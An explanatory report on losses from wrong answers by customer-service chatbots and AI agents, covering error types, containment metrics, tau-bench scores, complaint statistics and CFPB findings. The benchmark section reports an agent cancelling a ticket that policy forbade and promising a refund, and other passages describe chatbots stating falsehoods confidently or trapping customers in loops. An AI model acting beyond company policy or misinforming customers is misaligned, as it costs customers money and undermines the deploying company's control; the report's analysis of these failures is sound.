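# Who bears the cost when customer-facing AI systems give wrong answers

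## Wrong answers, the losses they cause and the parties involved

Customer-facing AI systems answer a company's customers by text or voice, and newer versions also act on customers' accounts. Banks, telecom companies, airlines and shops use them to explain bills, diagnose faults, change bookings and decide on refunds. They work at all hours and usually cost less per conversation than an employee does. They also make mistakes. Some are harmless, while others leave a customer with a late fee, a lost refund or a wasted afternoon.

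The company chooses the system and keeps the savings, but the customer is usually the first to be affected by a mistake. Whether the company pays for it depends on whether the customer notices, complains and wins. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's false statement about a fare, but many other wrong answers involve sums too small to sue over.

### From menus to agents

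Companies automated customer service long before language models. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a June 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), traces the history. Call centres took over much of the work of bank branches, then adopted phone menus that callers navigate by pressing numbers. Text chat followed, along with rule-based chatbots, which match a customer's words against keywords or a decision tree and return a reply from a fixed list. Such a chatbot may not be very useful, but the company can read every possible reply before launch.

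Virgin Media O2 (2026), a British broadband and mobile operator, said that callers were sometimes passed from team to team when their question fitted none of the phone menu's options. Most callers now state their reason for calling in their own words, and software sorts the calls. The company counted 1.3 million fewer transfers in 2025 than in 2024. It had also trained 5,000 staff to handle a wider range of questions, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the software.

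Which?, a British consumer group, describes a large language model as a model that developers train on a vast amount of text to carry out language tasks. Unlike a rule-based chatbot, it composes each reply afresh, and nobody at the company normally sees the exact wording before the customer does. Because a general model has no reliable record of one company's tariffs or returns policy, companies connect it to their own documents. When a customer asks a question, the software searches the help pages and policies and passes the closest passages to the model, which writes a reply from them. The reply can be wrong because a document is out of date, the search misses the relevant passage, or the model adds something that no document contains.

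The newest systems, which the industry calls agents, also carry out the request. Intercom, which sells one, describes the process in *Autonomous Resolution*. The agent identifies what the customer wants, gathers evidence, applies the company's policies, acts in the company's systems and confirms the result with the customer. For a refund, that could mean finding the order, comparing its date with the returns policy and sending the money back. A mistake in this process can leave the customer with a cancelled phone line or a missing payment as well as bad advice.

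In September 2026, for example, Virgin Media O2 put an AI voice agent on calls about routine broadband faults, according to Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls*. The company already used AI to prompt its human advisers during calls, but the new agent talks to customers itself. Virgin Media O2 developed it with Sierra, a conversational-AI firm. The day before the launch, Virgin Media O2's co-owner Liberty Global announced a three-year agreement to use Sierra's technology for chat, voice and text across its European operators, which have 80 million connections in total. In *Virgin Media UK co-parent Liberty Global adopt new AI chatbot for support*, the telecoms writer Mark Jackson (2026) mentioned the deal alongside reports of a £600 million cost-cutting plan at Virgin Media O2.

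Virgin Media O2 has been cautious so far in rolling out its AI voice agent. Routine faults make up a small proportion of the operator's calls, as Jackson (2026) noted in *Virgin Media O2 UK launch a new AI voice agent*, and the company plans to add other problems gradually. Callers can still reach a person. A month after the launch, the company had not published results or set a date for publishing them, according to EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026), so outsiders could not tell how often the agent was right.

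### What counts as a wrong answer

A wrong answer is a reply or action that is false, misleading by omission or unresponsive, or that denies the customer something the company owes. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning and roughly follows regulators' concerns. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns businesses about misleading customers through what their agents "do and do not say". It also describes an agent that overlooks the company's own extended returns policy when deciding on a refund. In October 2026, New York City's consumer department proposed a rule against repeatedly sending customers to menus that do not answer their questions, or giving them irrelevant or incorrect information (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026).

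The invented examples below set each kind of wrong answer beside a correct answer that might annoy the customer just as much.

| Kind | Wrong answer | Correct answer the customer may dislike |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The reply states that a contract has no exit fee. It has one. | The reply gives the exit fee accurately, and it is high. |
| Misleading omission | A customer asks how to return a coat. The reply explains the postage and leaves out the deadline, which is tomorrow. | The reply gives the deadline, which the customer has already missed. |
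| Unresponsive loop | A person without an account disputes a bill, and every reply asks for an account login. | The system asks once for the bill's reference number, then deals with the dispute. |
| Wrongly refused entitlement | The system refuses a return on day 40, although the company allows 60 days. | The system refuses the same return on day 61, when no other right to a refund applies. |
| Wrong action | A customer asks to cancel one of two phone lines, and the system cancels both. | The system cancels the right line and charges the fee in the contract. |

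In every row, the test is whether the reply or action was consistent with the facts, the contract and the law at the time. Customer satisfaction is a poor substitute, because a customer may be pleased with a promised credit that will never arrive or angry at an accurate explanation of a fee.

The kinds of wrong answer overlap, since a false statement about a deadline can also be the reason for refusing a refund. They are still worth separating because some are harder for customers to notice than others. A customer who doubts a statement can look it up, but an omission gives them nothing to doubt, and they may not notice a wrong action until the next bill. Customers notice a loop immediately, but that doesn't help them get out of it. Regulators call it a "doom loop" when the system keeps repeating unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a person.

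### What the customer can lose

Money is the most visible loss. One credit card customer complained to the CFPB that the bank's virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles" on the day a payment was due. The customer expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record, which could cost more than the fee if it made later borrowing more expensive. The complaint gives only the customer's side, but it shows how a virtual assistant can cost a customer money without stating anything false.

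Lost time is harder to value in money. In another CFPB complaint, a customer said their bank's chat service had promised to open a dispute and credit the account within 48 hours but did neither. The customer returned, received the same promise, waited again and was on a third conversation when they wrote to the regulator. It is unclear whether people or software sent the replies, but the customer lost the time either way. A refund that a company wrongly keeps is a transfer, because the company gains what the customer loses, whereas nobody gains the lost time.

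Customers can also lose a right through delay, because there are time limits for returning goods, cancelling contracts and disputing charges. If a reply gives the returns period as 30 days when it is 14, a customer who sends the goods back on day 20 may lose the full amount they paid.

Customers may also go uncompensated for the effort of proving an error, even when the company admits it. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, decided such a case in 2025, though it involved no AI. In *DRN-5671811*, Barclays accepted that it had given a customer, Mr O, inaccurate information from a script. He had spotted the mistake immediately and spent some time pursuing it. The ombudsman found that the script had not misled him and that the impact on him was minimal, and awarded nothing. A customer who complains about a chatbot's answer may also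 have to show what the answer was, when the company holds the full log.

Losses from an AI system's wrong answers are difficult to measure and easy to overstate, because complaints rarely separate them from losses caused by the original problem. Protect Borrowers (2026), a US campaign group, collected complaints about the relaunched Bilt credit card, which customers use to pay rent. A law student in Boston reported that Bilt took the money at once but paid the landlord almost a week late. The text bot directed the student to email, which brought a generic reply that did not address the problem. The payment operation caused the late rent, while the wrong answers wasted the student's time and caused any fee that a prompt and useful reply would have prevented.

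### Who suffers, who is liable and who pays

Several businesses may be involved in producing one reply. The deployer provides the system to its own customers, the vendor sells the system to the deployer, and the model developer trains the underlying AI model. For example, Virgin Media O2 is a deployer and Sierra is its vendor. A deployer can also build more of the system itself, as Wells Fargo did when it launched its assistant, Fargo, on Google's cloud platform. Some firms have more than one role. Anthropic is both a model developer and a deployer, because it supplies AI models to Intercom and has chosen Intercom's agent, Fin, for its own customer service.

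Two other groups outside the conversation may share the cost. An insurer may cover some of the deployer's or vendor's losses, and other customers may pay through higher prices.

Suppose a deployer's agent wrongly refuses a £60 refund. The customer bears the loss first, but legal liability is a separate matter. The CMA tells British businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another firm designed or provided it. So the customer has a claim against the deployer and need not work out whether the vendor's software or the developer's model failed.

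Who finally bears the loss depends on whether the customer claims and whether the deployer can pass the loss on. If the customer gives up, the deployer keeps the £60, even if the customer was legally entitled to it. If the customer claims and wins, the deployer pays the refund and the cost of handling the complaint. It may then recover part of that from an insurer, or from the vendor if their contract allows it. The vendor may have a claim against the model developer. The deployer may also raise its prices a little, so that people who never used the chatbot help pay for its mistake. The first customer will probably never be compensated for the hours spent on the claim.

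A mistake can also benefit the customer. If the agent sends £60 to someone who is not entitled to it, the deployer bears the loss first and has to decide whether to ask for the money back.

### Containment and resolution

A customer-service system's containment rate is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human employee, whether or not the system solved the customer's problem. Its resolution rate is the share of conversations in which the problem was solved.

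In a hypothetical 100 conversations, 30 customers reach an employee, the system solves the problem for 45, and 25 give up. The containment rate is 70%, but the system's resolution rate is 45%. The 25 who gave up count as contained because the measure records only whether an employee joined the conversation. In *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa points out that solved and abandoned problems look identical on a dashboard that tracks containment. He adds that people with little free time give up sooner, so a process that rewards persistence favours customers with more time.

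Measuring resolution would fix this if companies knew which problems they had solved, but they often infer it from the customer's silence. Microsoft's tool for building agents counts a session as resolved when the user confirms success or when success is "implied", according to Microsoft's *Agent business value metrics reference*. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* explains that, for agents that use generative AI to steer the conversation, success is implied if the session times out while no plan is waiting for the user's input. A session can therefore count as resolved when a customer reads a false answer and closes the window, though not when the customer leaves without answering a question from the agent.

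Intercom similarly bills a conversation as a resolution when the user gets an answer and does not ask for further help, as its staff explained in reply to a customer's complaint in bosbeest's *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. On the same forum, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026) objects that a customer who stops replying may still have the problem, and that even one who confirms the solution may discover later that it failed. Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) acknowledges this but raises a concern about customers who return by another route, such as the phone.

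Repeat contact is a useful check on these figures, and it also costs the company money. In October 2026, Virgin Media O2 announced a team of 150 people in Newcastle to help with repeat calls (Jackson, 2026, *Virgin Media O2 create new team in Newcastle*). New York City's draft rule would require businesses to count, at least once a year, the automated conversations resolved without a transfer and those with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Brinsa observes that the second count would miss customers who gave up and never returned.

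Even an honestly reported resolution rate can hide large differences between types of request. New York City cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes.

### An invented company

Some of the questions about cost need arithmetic, and one invented company can serve for all of it. It holds 1,000,000 AI conversations a year and gives a wrong answer in 5% of them:

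1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000 wrong answers a year.

These numbers are illustrative, and the 5% is not an estimate of any real system's error rate. At 1% the company would give 10,000 wrong answers, and at 10%, 100,000. The 50,000 figure includes all five kinds of wrong answer, with at most one per conversation, and excludes correct answers that customers dislike.

Some of those 50,000 customers will notice at once and call back. Others will find out when a bill arrives, and some never will. The number of wrong answers could double without changing the company's containment rate, as long as the same number of customers reached an employee.

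## How often the answers are wrong and what complaint figures show

Researchers can estimate how often AI systems give wrong answers by testing them on problems with a known correct outcome. A test can catch a mistake that no customer would notice, but it usually involves invented customers and an invented company. Regulators can also look at complaints from real customers, but these leave out people who never noticed the mistake or didn't think it worth pursuing.

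Test results and complaint figures give very different impressions. On the tests, the best models fail from under 1% to about half of tasks, depending on difficulty. Yet in March 2026 a British telecom trade body reported that its members had seen few complaints about AI.

### How a customer-service test works

The best-known tests are the tau-bench family, which researchers at Sierra, the vendor behind Virgin Media O2's voice agent, started in 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an AI agent by having it talk to a language model that plays the customer. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records. Afterwards, a program compares the company's database with how a correct agent would have left it.

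The older tasks involve airline bookings, retail orders and mobile phone faults. In the phone tasks, the simulated customer has separate tools, so the agent has to use its own tools and also talk the customer through the repair.

An agent running on the small model GPT-4o mini failed in two runs from OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a public leaderboard for the airline tasks. In the first, a customer asked to cancel a cheap ticket that the policy did not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. It failed because the database should not have changed. In the second, a customer asked to downgrade five bookings and asked for the total saving. The agent made all five changes correctly but gave the saving as $14,965 instead of $23,553. It failed because the correct figure appeared nowhere in its messages.

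The scoring is too strict in some places and too lenient in others. The program looks for the exact digits "23553", so an agent that wrote "$23,552.50" would fail, although hardly any customer would mind. But when the right outcome is a refusal, an agent passes if it doesn't change the database. It could give a false reason for refusing, or transfer every customer to a human, and still pass.

The checks therefore work best at catching wrong actions and refusals to give customers something they were entitled to. They also catch agents stuck in a loop, since a run that reaches 200 steps scores zero. They would miss many misleading omissions, and they count false statements only if the task's author listed the information that the agent had to give, so a 90% pass rate doesn't mean that 90% of customers heard nothing false.

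### The newest scores

The strongest models now do well on the older tasks. In *J-tau* (October 2026), Yano, Hirako and colleagues published a Japanese version of the test with corrected tasks and scoring. They ran 18 models on each task three times. The table shows the average share of tasks that five of those models passed. In the Qwen models' names, the number before the first "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

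| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-FP8 | 83.3% | 85.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.3% | 35.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.0% | 6.7% | 33.6% |

These corrections matter for anyone comparing vendors' claims. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess. The original scoring also discarded runs in which a model kept producing empty or malformed replies, instead of counting them as failures. Qwen3.5-4B passed 93.3% of the English airline tasks under that scoring, but 28.7% when the researchers counted its empty replies as failures.

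Some of the remaining failures are not the agent's fault. GLM-5.2, one of the best open models, failed 63 of its 342 retail runs. The researchers used another AI model to classify the causes, and it attributed 23 failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the test itself. If that is right, the agent was at fault in about 7% of runs, compared with an overall failure rate of 18%.

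OpenRouter's scores on the English airline tasks are lower. On November 20, 2026, the best model, GPT-5.1, passed 80.0% and the worst passed 12%. OpenRouter uses a different model to play the customer and warns that changing this model shifts every score, so the results are more useful for comparing models within one version of the test than for estimating an absolute error rate. Still, scores have improved since 2024, when the best models that Yao and colleagues tested passed fewer than half of the tasks.

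Banking tasks are harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented bank with 698 documents about its products and internal procedures. On average, a task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 uses of the bank's tools. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page can't use them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the agent has to cancel it instead because of the rules for that card and its recent transactions.

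Many failures in this test would be hard for a customer to spot. In about 23% of failures, the agent searched inefficiently or made an assumption it should have checked. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, for example, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards and ignored the other accounts. In about 5%, the agent did things in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, so a customer who wants both can lose the increase if the agent opens the dispute first.

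The best score on the banking test has doubled since March 2026, when GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of tasks. GPT-5.5 later passed 37.4%, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026). Qwen3.8 Max now leads the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, with 51.3%, but it still fails almost half of the tasks. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 are less than a point behind.

The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are not among those three leaders, but this may not reflect their ability. Before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Artificial Analysis had already replaced the banking test in its main index with AutomationBench-AA, which tests general business workflows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, up from 31.4% for the previous version. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. AutomationBench covers more than customer service,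 so it is only a rough guide, but the scores suggest that the strongest models still fail often on long office tasks and are improving quickly.

### Getting it right every time

A pass rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is

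0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

If eight customers bring the same problem to this agent, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer.

The calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail on every task. A second agent that always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and always fails the other 10% would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90% too, because repeating a task never changes the result. A customer who doubts a wrong answer from the first agent can ask again and will probably get the right one, whereas the second agent will repeat its wrong answer, which the customer may take as confirmation.

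Real agents fall between the two. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the banking tasks on a single attempt. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have passed all four attempts about 2% of the time (0.374⁴ ≈ 0.02), but Sierra reports 20.6%. So the model handles some kinds of request dependably and gets others wrong almost every time. This partly helps companies, because they can find the requests that go wrong and send them to employees.

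The outcome still depends partly on chance. GPT-4o mini wrongly cancelled the airline ticket in one run and correctly refused to cancel it in another. A company that tested this request only once before launch could easily have missed the problem.

### Why a live system may do better or worse

A company may not use the best model, but a cheap one isn't necessarily bad, at least for English requests like those in OpenRouter's airline tasks. GPT-5.1 cost $0.39 per task, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash cost $0.015 and passed 77.9% of the tasks. Choosing the cheaper model would cut a company's model bill by 96% and lower the pass rate by about two percentage points, which is not much more than the variation between runs.

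The choice of model can matter much more in other languages than in English. Yano and colleagues tested models on the same airline tasks in English and Japanese. GLM-5.2 passed 94% in English and 91% in Japanese, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 83% to 53%. Part of that drop may come from the simulated customer, which probably followed its instructions less faithfully in Japanese. Still, a company that tests a small model only in English could badly overestimate how well it serves customers who use other languages.

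The company's own records can also cause problems. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding systems to build customer-service agents from the kind of material a business actually has, including handbooks, old support conversations, spreadsheets and email threads. Some of the rules were available only from a simulated client, so the coding systems had to ask for them. Each conversation also had a cost limit, and the tightest limits ruled out the strongest models.

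The best coding system built agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, while an expert-written reference version passed 82.2%. The coding systems searched the records by keyword instead of reading them, asked the client almost nothing and kept the first design that ran. Most companies buy from a vendor with experienced engineers, so the lower figure does not predict how their agents will perform. But the gap shows how much accuracy can depend on the people or systems that set up the agent.

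Real customers are also less helpful than simulated ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people across 165 airline and retail tasks. They found that simulated customers were too cooperative, gave most of the information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

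The size of the effect is less certain. With the AI customers in the study's main results, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by an average of about 10 to 22 percentage points, after the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty. The agent's success rate also differed by about 8 points between one group of people and another. Some of the gap is therefore ordinary variation between customers, but a live system will probably do somewhat worse than it does in simulation.

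There is also good reason to expect a live system to do better than it does in tests, because test designers choose difficult requests, while many real customers want to know when a parcel will arrive. Suppose that 90% of a company's conversations are simple and its agent gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 10% are difficult and it gets 40% of them wrong. In 1,000,000 conversations, it would give 9,000 wrong answers to simple requests and 40,000 to difficult ones. The overall error rate would be 4.9%, even though the agent would do badly on a hard test. About four in five of the wrong answers would go to customers with difficult problems.

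Companies can also limit the damage by handing difficult cases to employees. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions distressed customers and routes their cases. Its developers report handoff precision and recall above 90%, meaning that more than nine in ten of the cases it handed over belonged with a person, and that it handed over more than nine in ten of the cases that did. Accuracy and compliance were consistently above 75–80%. The developers ran these tests themselves and measured the agent's gain in accuracy over the older system on invented scenarios, so the results aren't an error rate for real conversations.

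*Ofcom Call for Views* (2026), a response to the British telecom regulator from the trade body Comms Council UK, reports that telecom companies' chatbots sometimes gave confident but incorrect replies even when they drew on the company's own content. Some members concluded that they could not fully trust their chatbots' answers after finding that the chatbots misinterpreted or oversimplified policies. The response doesn't give an error rate, but these companies have more reason to play down such errors than to exaggerate them.

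### The comparison with employees

Human employees make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with the answers customers would otherwise have received. If employees at the invented company would have been wrong in 7% of the same 1,000,000 conversations, they would have given 70,000 wrong answers, and the AI system's 50,000 would be 20,000 fewer. If employees would have been wrong in only 2%, the system would have added 30,000 wrong answers.

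The tau-bench results don't settle which is closer to the truth. According to Shi and colleagues, reviewers worked through every banking task by hand to confirm that it was solvable, but they had the relevant documents already picked out for them. An employee would have to find those documents with a customer waiting on the phone. The 82.2% in the agent-building test is the score of an AI agent designed by experts, not of a human. In the study with 451 people, the participants played customers served by an AI agent.

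A more informative test would put the same questions to a company's chatbot and its employees and check both sets of answers against the contract. Mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, could do this without the company's help. Comms Council UK suggests that AI could carry out such checks on chatbots and automated voice systems, which would make the checks cheaper.

The pattern of mistakes may matter as well as the number. An employee who misremembers a returns policy misleads only the customers they deal with, while a chatbot with an outdated document can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Employees who read from a faulty script, as at Barclays, also repeat one mistake many times. A repeated mistake is easier to correct once someone finds it, but it can do more harm before then.

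### What complaint figures count

Most published complaint figures don't record whether AI was involved. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) ranks the country's larger telecom companies each quarter. According to ACMA's *Telco complaints data highlights wait times and escalations*, the 33 ranked companies took an average of 5.9 days to resolve a complaint in October to December 2025, up from 5.7 days in the previous quarter. Vonex was the slowest at 22 days, while Telstra, the largest operator, took 8 days.

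Customers referred 7.3% of their complaints to the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, which handles disputes that a company and its customer could not settle. Wark's report for the news agency AAP, *AI chatbots pushing buttons of weary telco customers*, gives a figure of 7.1%, up from 6.9%. It mentions 36 companies instead of 33 and puts some of them in different positions, so it probably describes an earlier quarter.

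Wark links the rise to chatbots, and two academics in the article describe customers getting caught in loops or having to repeat their complaint to an employee. They may well be right about individual cases, but the referral rate isn't enough to confirm it. The ombudsman also told Wark that issues involving financial hardship had risen by 71.9% in a year, and customers who can't pay their bills could push up referrals even if every chatbot answered correctly.

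The British figures have the same limitation. Ofcom's *Latest telecoms and pay-TV complaints revealed* (2026) divides complaints by provider and by service, such as broadband or mobile. In the last quarter of 2025, O2 drew the most mobile complaints, mainly about contracts, after it and other operators announced price rises. If a chatbot had quoted an O2 customer the wrong exit fee, the customer might reasonably have called it a contract issue.

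The CFPB's public complaint database in the United States contains more detail. It sorts complaints by financial product and issue, and includes the customer's own account if the customer agrees to publication. Researchers can search these accounts for words such as "chatbot" to learn what kinds of things go wrong, but they can't calculate an error rate. The search misses customers who write only that "the bank told me" something because they don't know or care whether software was involved, and the database has no record of the conversations that went well.

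China's market regulator received 6,969 complaints about AI customer service in after-sales service for online shopping in 2024, 56.3% more than the year before, according to *Consumer complaints rise over AI customer service failures* (Xu, 2025). Customers complained of irrelevant replies and difficulty reaching an employee.

This shows that customers do complain about AI when a regulator counts such complaints, but the increase is hard to interpret. Companies were adopting these systems at the same time, so complaints could have risen while the error rate fell. The total is also small for all of China's online shopping. The complaints Xu describes are about loops and irrelevant replies, which any customer can recognise. Customers are less likely to complain about a chatbot that makes a plausible false statement about a returns policy.

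Surveys can reach people who never complained. In the 2023 Gartner survey that New York City cites, chatbots resolved far fewer billing disputes than returns and cancellations. Brinsa notes that they therefore did worst when customers disputed money a company had already taken. The survey predates current agents, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also relied on customers' own reports, so a customer who believed a false answer may have counted it as a success.

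### Few errors or few complaints?

Comms Council UK, a trade body, reports that its members are "not yet seeing large volumes of complaints explicitly about AI tools". It adds that Ofcom said in a meeting that it had not seen significant numbers of complaints about chatbots and their false statements either. It concludes that Ofcom should monitor the situation and offer guidance rather than write new rules for AI.

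The same document describes members who can't fully trust their chatbots' answers, so the simplest explanation, that the chatbots rarely make mistakes, isn't convincing.

A better argument for the companies is that they catch the mistakes first. Comms Council UK says its members mainly use chatbots for simple questions, basic billing queries and sorting requests. Many are reluctant to let AI make binding decisions about contracts or compensation, and those that found errors require an employee to review replies before customers see them. If most members are this careful, few wrong answers will reach customers and few complaints will follow. That would be a success, but we couldn't infer much from it about a company that lets an AI agent talk to customers directly.

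Some errors probably also reach customers without ever becoming complaints about AI. The trade body warns that customers may not realise they are talking to an AI tool, in which case they are unlikely to complain about one. Others notice the problem and give up. Brinsa quotes a New Yorker who dreaded returning a pharmacy's call because it meant shouting at an AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dose, the choice was to go there in person or do without the prescription. This person wrote to the city only because it had asked for comments on a proposed rule.

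The evidence doesn't show how much each of these explanations contributes. Careful use of AI may account for most of the low figure among Comms Council UK's members, who are still at an early stage of adopting it. Careful use will probably explain less as companies give agents more freedom. A low number of complaints explicitly about AI is weak evidence of a low error rate, because the number depends heavily on whether customers can recognise the error and its source.

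### From wrong answers to compensation

Complaint figures can leave out most wrong answers. The invented company gives 50,000 wrong answers a year. Suppose customers notice 20,000 of them and complain about 10,000, and the company pays compensation for 5,000. These proportions are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all wrong answers |
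|---|---|---|---|
| The system gives a wrong answer | 50,000 | | 100% |
| The customer notices | 20,000 | 40% | 40% |
| The customer complains | 10,000 | 50% | 20% |
| The customer receives compensation | 5,000 | 50% | 10% |

The compensation rate, p, is the share of wrong answers for which the customer is in the end repaid:

p = 5,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.1.

Multiplying the three steps, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, gives 0.1, so nine in ten customers who get a wrong answer receive nothing. The company's complaints department would see half of the people who complain receive compensation, which might seem generous.

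The value of p varies with the kind of mistake, because customers notice some kinds more easily than others. If customers noticed 30,000 of the wrong answers instead of 20,000 and the other proportions stayed the same, the company would compensate 7,500 of them and p would rise to 0.15. Clearer bills or a written record of each conversation might raise p in this way, even if the company handled complaints as before.

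The number of complaints can also stay the same while the number of errors changes. If the system gave 100,000 wrong answers and customers noticed only 20% of them, the company would still receive 10,000 complaints. A manager who watched only complaints would not know that the error rate had doubled.

About 710 of the 10,000 complaints would reach an ombudsman at the 7.1% referral rate in Wark's report, or 730 at ACMA's 7.3%. Both figures are probably too high for chatbot errors, because the Australian rate covers every kind of telecom complaint and many wrong answers involve small sums. Even 710 cases would be only 1.4% of the 50,000 wrong answers, and the ombudsman might record most of them as disputes about bills or contracts.

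## What banking regulators have found about chatbots

The CFPB's June 2023 report on bank chatbots used customer complaints to show how a wrong answer can lead to a loss, though complaints are a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong. The bureau has since lost almost 40% of its staff. Regulators in Britain and Australia have published more recent work, but it mostly covers how financial firms use and manage AI and reveals little about how often a bank's chatbot is wrong.

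### The 2023 report

The bureau reviewed the market and read customer complaints. It did not test any bank's chatbot or estimate an error rate. It said the report imposed no obligations and did not interpret any law.

Its main figure came from the market research firm Insider Intelligence, which estimated that about 37% of the US population, or more than 98 million people, used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and expected 110.9 million users by 2026. The percentage probably refers to adults, because 98 million was only about 29% of all Americans. All ten of the largest commercial banks used chatbots. By October 2022, Bank of America's Erica had handled more than a billion interactions with nearly 32 million customers. These figures count everyone who used a chatbot, including people who gave up without an answer.

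The bureau quoted eight complaints, dated between June 2020 and January 2023. Most described a chatbot failing to help rather than stating something false. Much of the industry still used rule-based chatbots at the time. The bureau also warned that language models make false statements, but it relied on studies of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The report is therefore good evidence that chatbots failed to help bank customers, but weak evidence of how often a bank's own language model would mislead them.

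The bureau also cited a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot were more frustrated afterward and 78% still needed a human. It took these figures from a *Forbes* article about holiday customer service, so they probably weren't specific to banks.

### How customers get stuck

The bureau's report found that customers could get stuck in "doom loops" when their problems were beyond a chatbot's limited abilities. When a rule-based chatbot doesn't recognise a request, it falls back on a menu or a help page. If the customer rephrases the question and the chatbot still doesn't recognise it, the same menu or page appears again.

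One person received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe. The phone system asked for account details and the online chat repeatedly told them to log in, but they had no account with the company. The company had apparently designed both systems for its own customers and hadn't planned for someone who disputed being one.

Disputes are a particular problem for chatbots. The bureau warned that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses certain words, which is harder for people with limited English. Even when it recognises one, it may only be able to look up the record that the customer believes is wrong. For example, if a customer reports a $200 charge as a mistake, the chatbot may only confirm that the charge is on the account.

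Newer language models are much better at interpreting what customers mean, which should prevent many of these loops. But a model still can't resolve a dispute if the bank hasn't given it a tool for opening one, and its more fluent apologies may keep the customer in the conversation for longer.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

A wrong answer from a bank can cost money in several ways, and the loss often comes weeks later.

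Deadlines are one reason a chatbot's mistake can cost a customer money. Suppose a customer finds that a shop has charged their credit card twice for a $400 order. US law generally gives them 60 days after the bank sends the statement to dispute the charge in writing. The chatbot tells them it has opened a dispute, so they do nothing more. If it hasn't, and they discover this on day 70, the bank may refuse to investigate and they may have to pay the extra $400. The chat itself may not count as written notice, because banks can require customers to send disputes to a particular address.

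Fees can come sooner. The credit card customer who was stuck with a virtual assistant on the due date expected to be charged one. A late fee can make the next payment harder to meet for someone with very little money left, and the bureau warned that inappropriate fees could eventually contribute to a default.

Customers can also choose the wrong product. For example, a customer might ask a chatbot for the bank's best savings account and not be told about one that pays 4% interest. If they put $10,000 into an account that pays 3% instead, they lose about $100 a year. They may never find out, because their statement won't show the account they could have had.

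Finally, a chatbot can delay customers' access to their money or to a loan. One complaint described a company that wouldn't release transferred funds and left the customer to deal with bots. Another customer was trying to refinance a mortgage, but the lender couldn't obtain their credit report. An automated system confirmed that the report wasn't frozen, and the customer and the lender then spent two weeks trying to reach someone who could explain the problem. A delay like this can be expensive if interest rates rise before the loan goes through.

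In both cases, as with the late Bilt rent payment, the automated system probably didn't cause the original problem. The bureau showed that such losses were plausible and gave examples of some, but it did not estimate how many people suffered them or their total cost.

### The duties a chatbot could breach

*The CFPB has entered the chat*, a blog post that accompanied the report, lists duties that banks could breach through poor customer service. Banks have to give accurate information, resolve problems that stop customers from reaching their money or making payments, and protect customers' data. They also have legal duties to respond to disputes. The CFPB was concerned that a chatbot might not detect when a customer was exercising a federal right.

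Much of this is based on the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to their decisions. Abusive practices include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's lack of understanding.

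A false statement about a fee could be deceptive even if nobody at the bank meant to mislead anyone. The bureau had repeatedly found that inaccurate information, including information from customer service employees, could violate the ban, so it was applying an established rule to a new technology. A doom loop would be harder to call deceptive, since the chatbot may not have stated anything false. The bureau would probably have had to argue that the loop was unfair because customers couldn't avoid the harm it caused.

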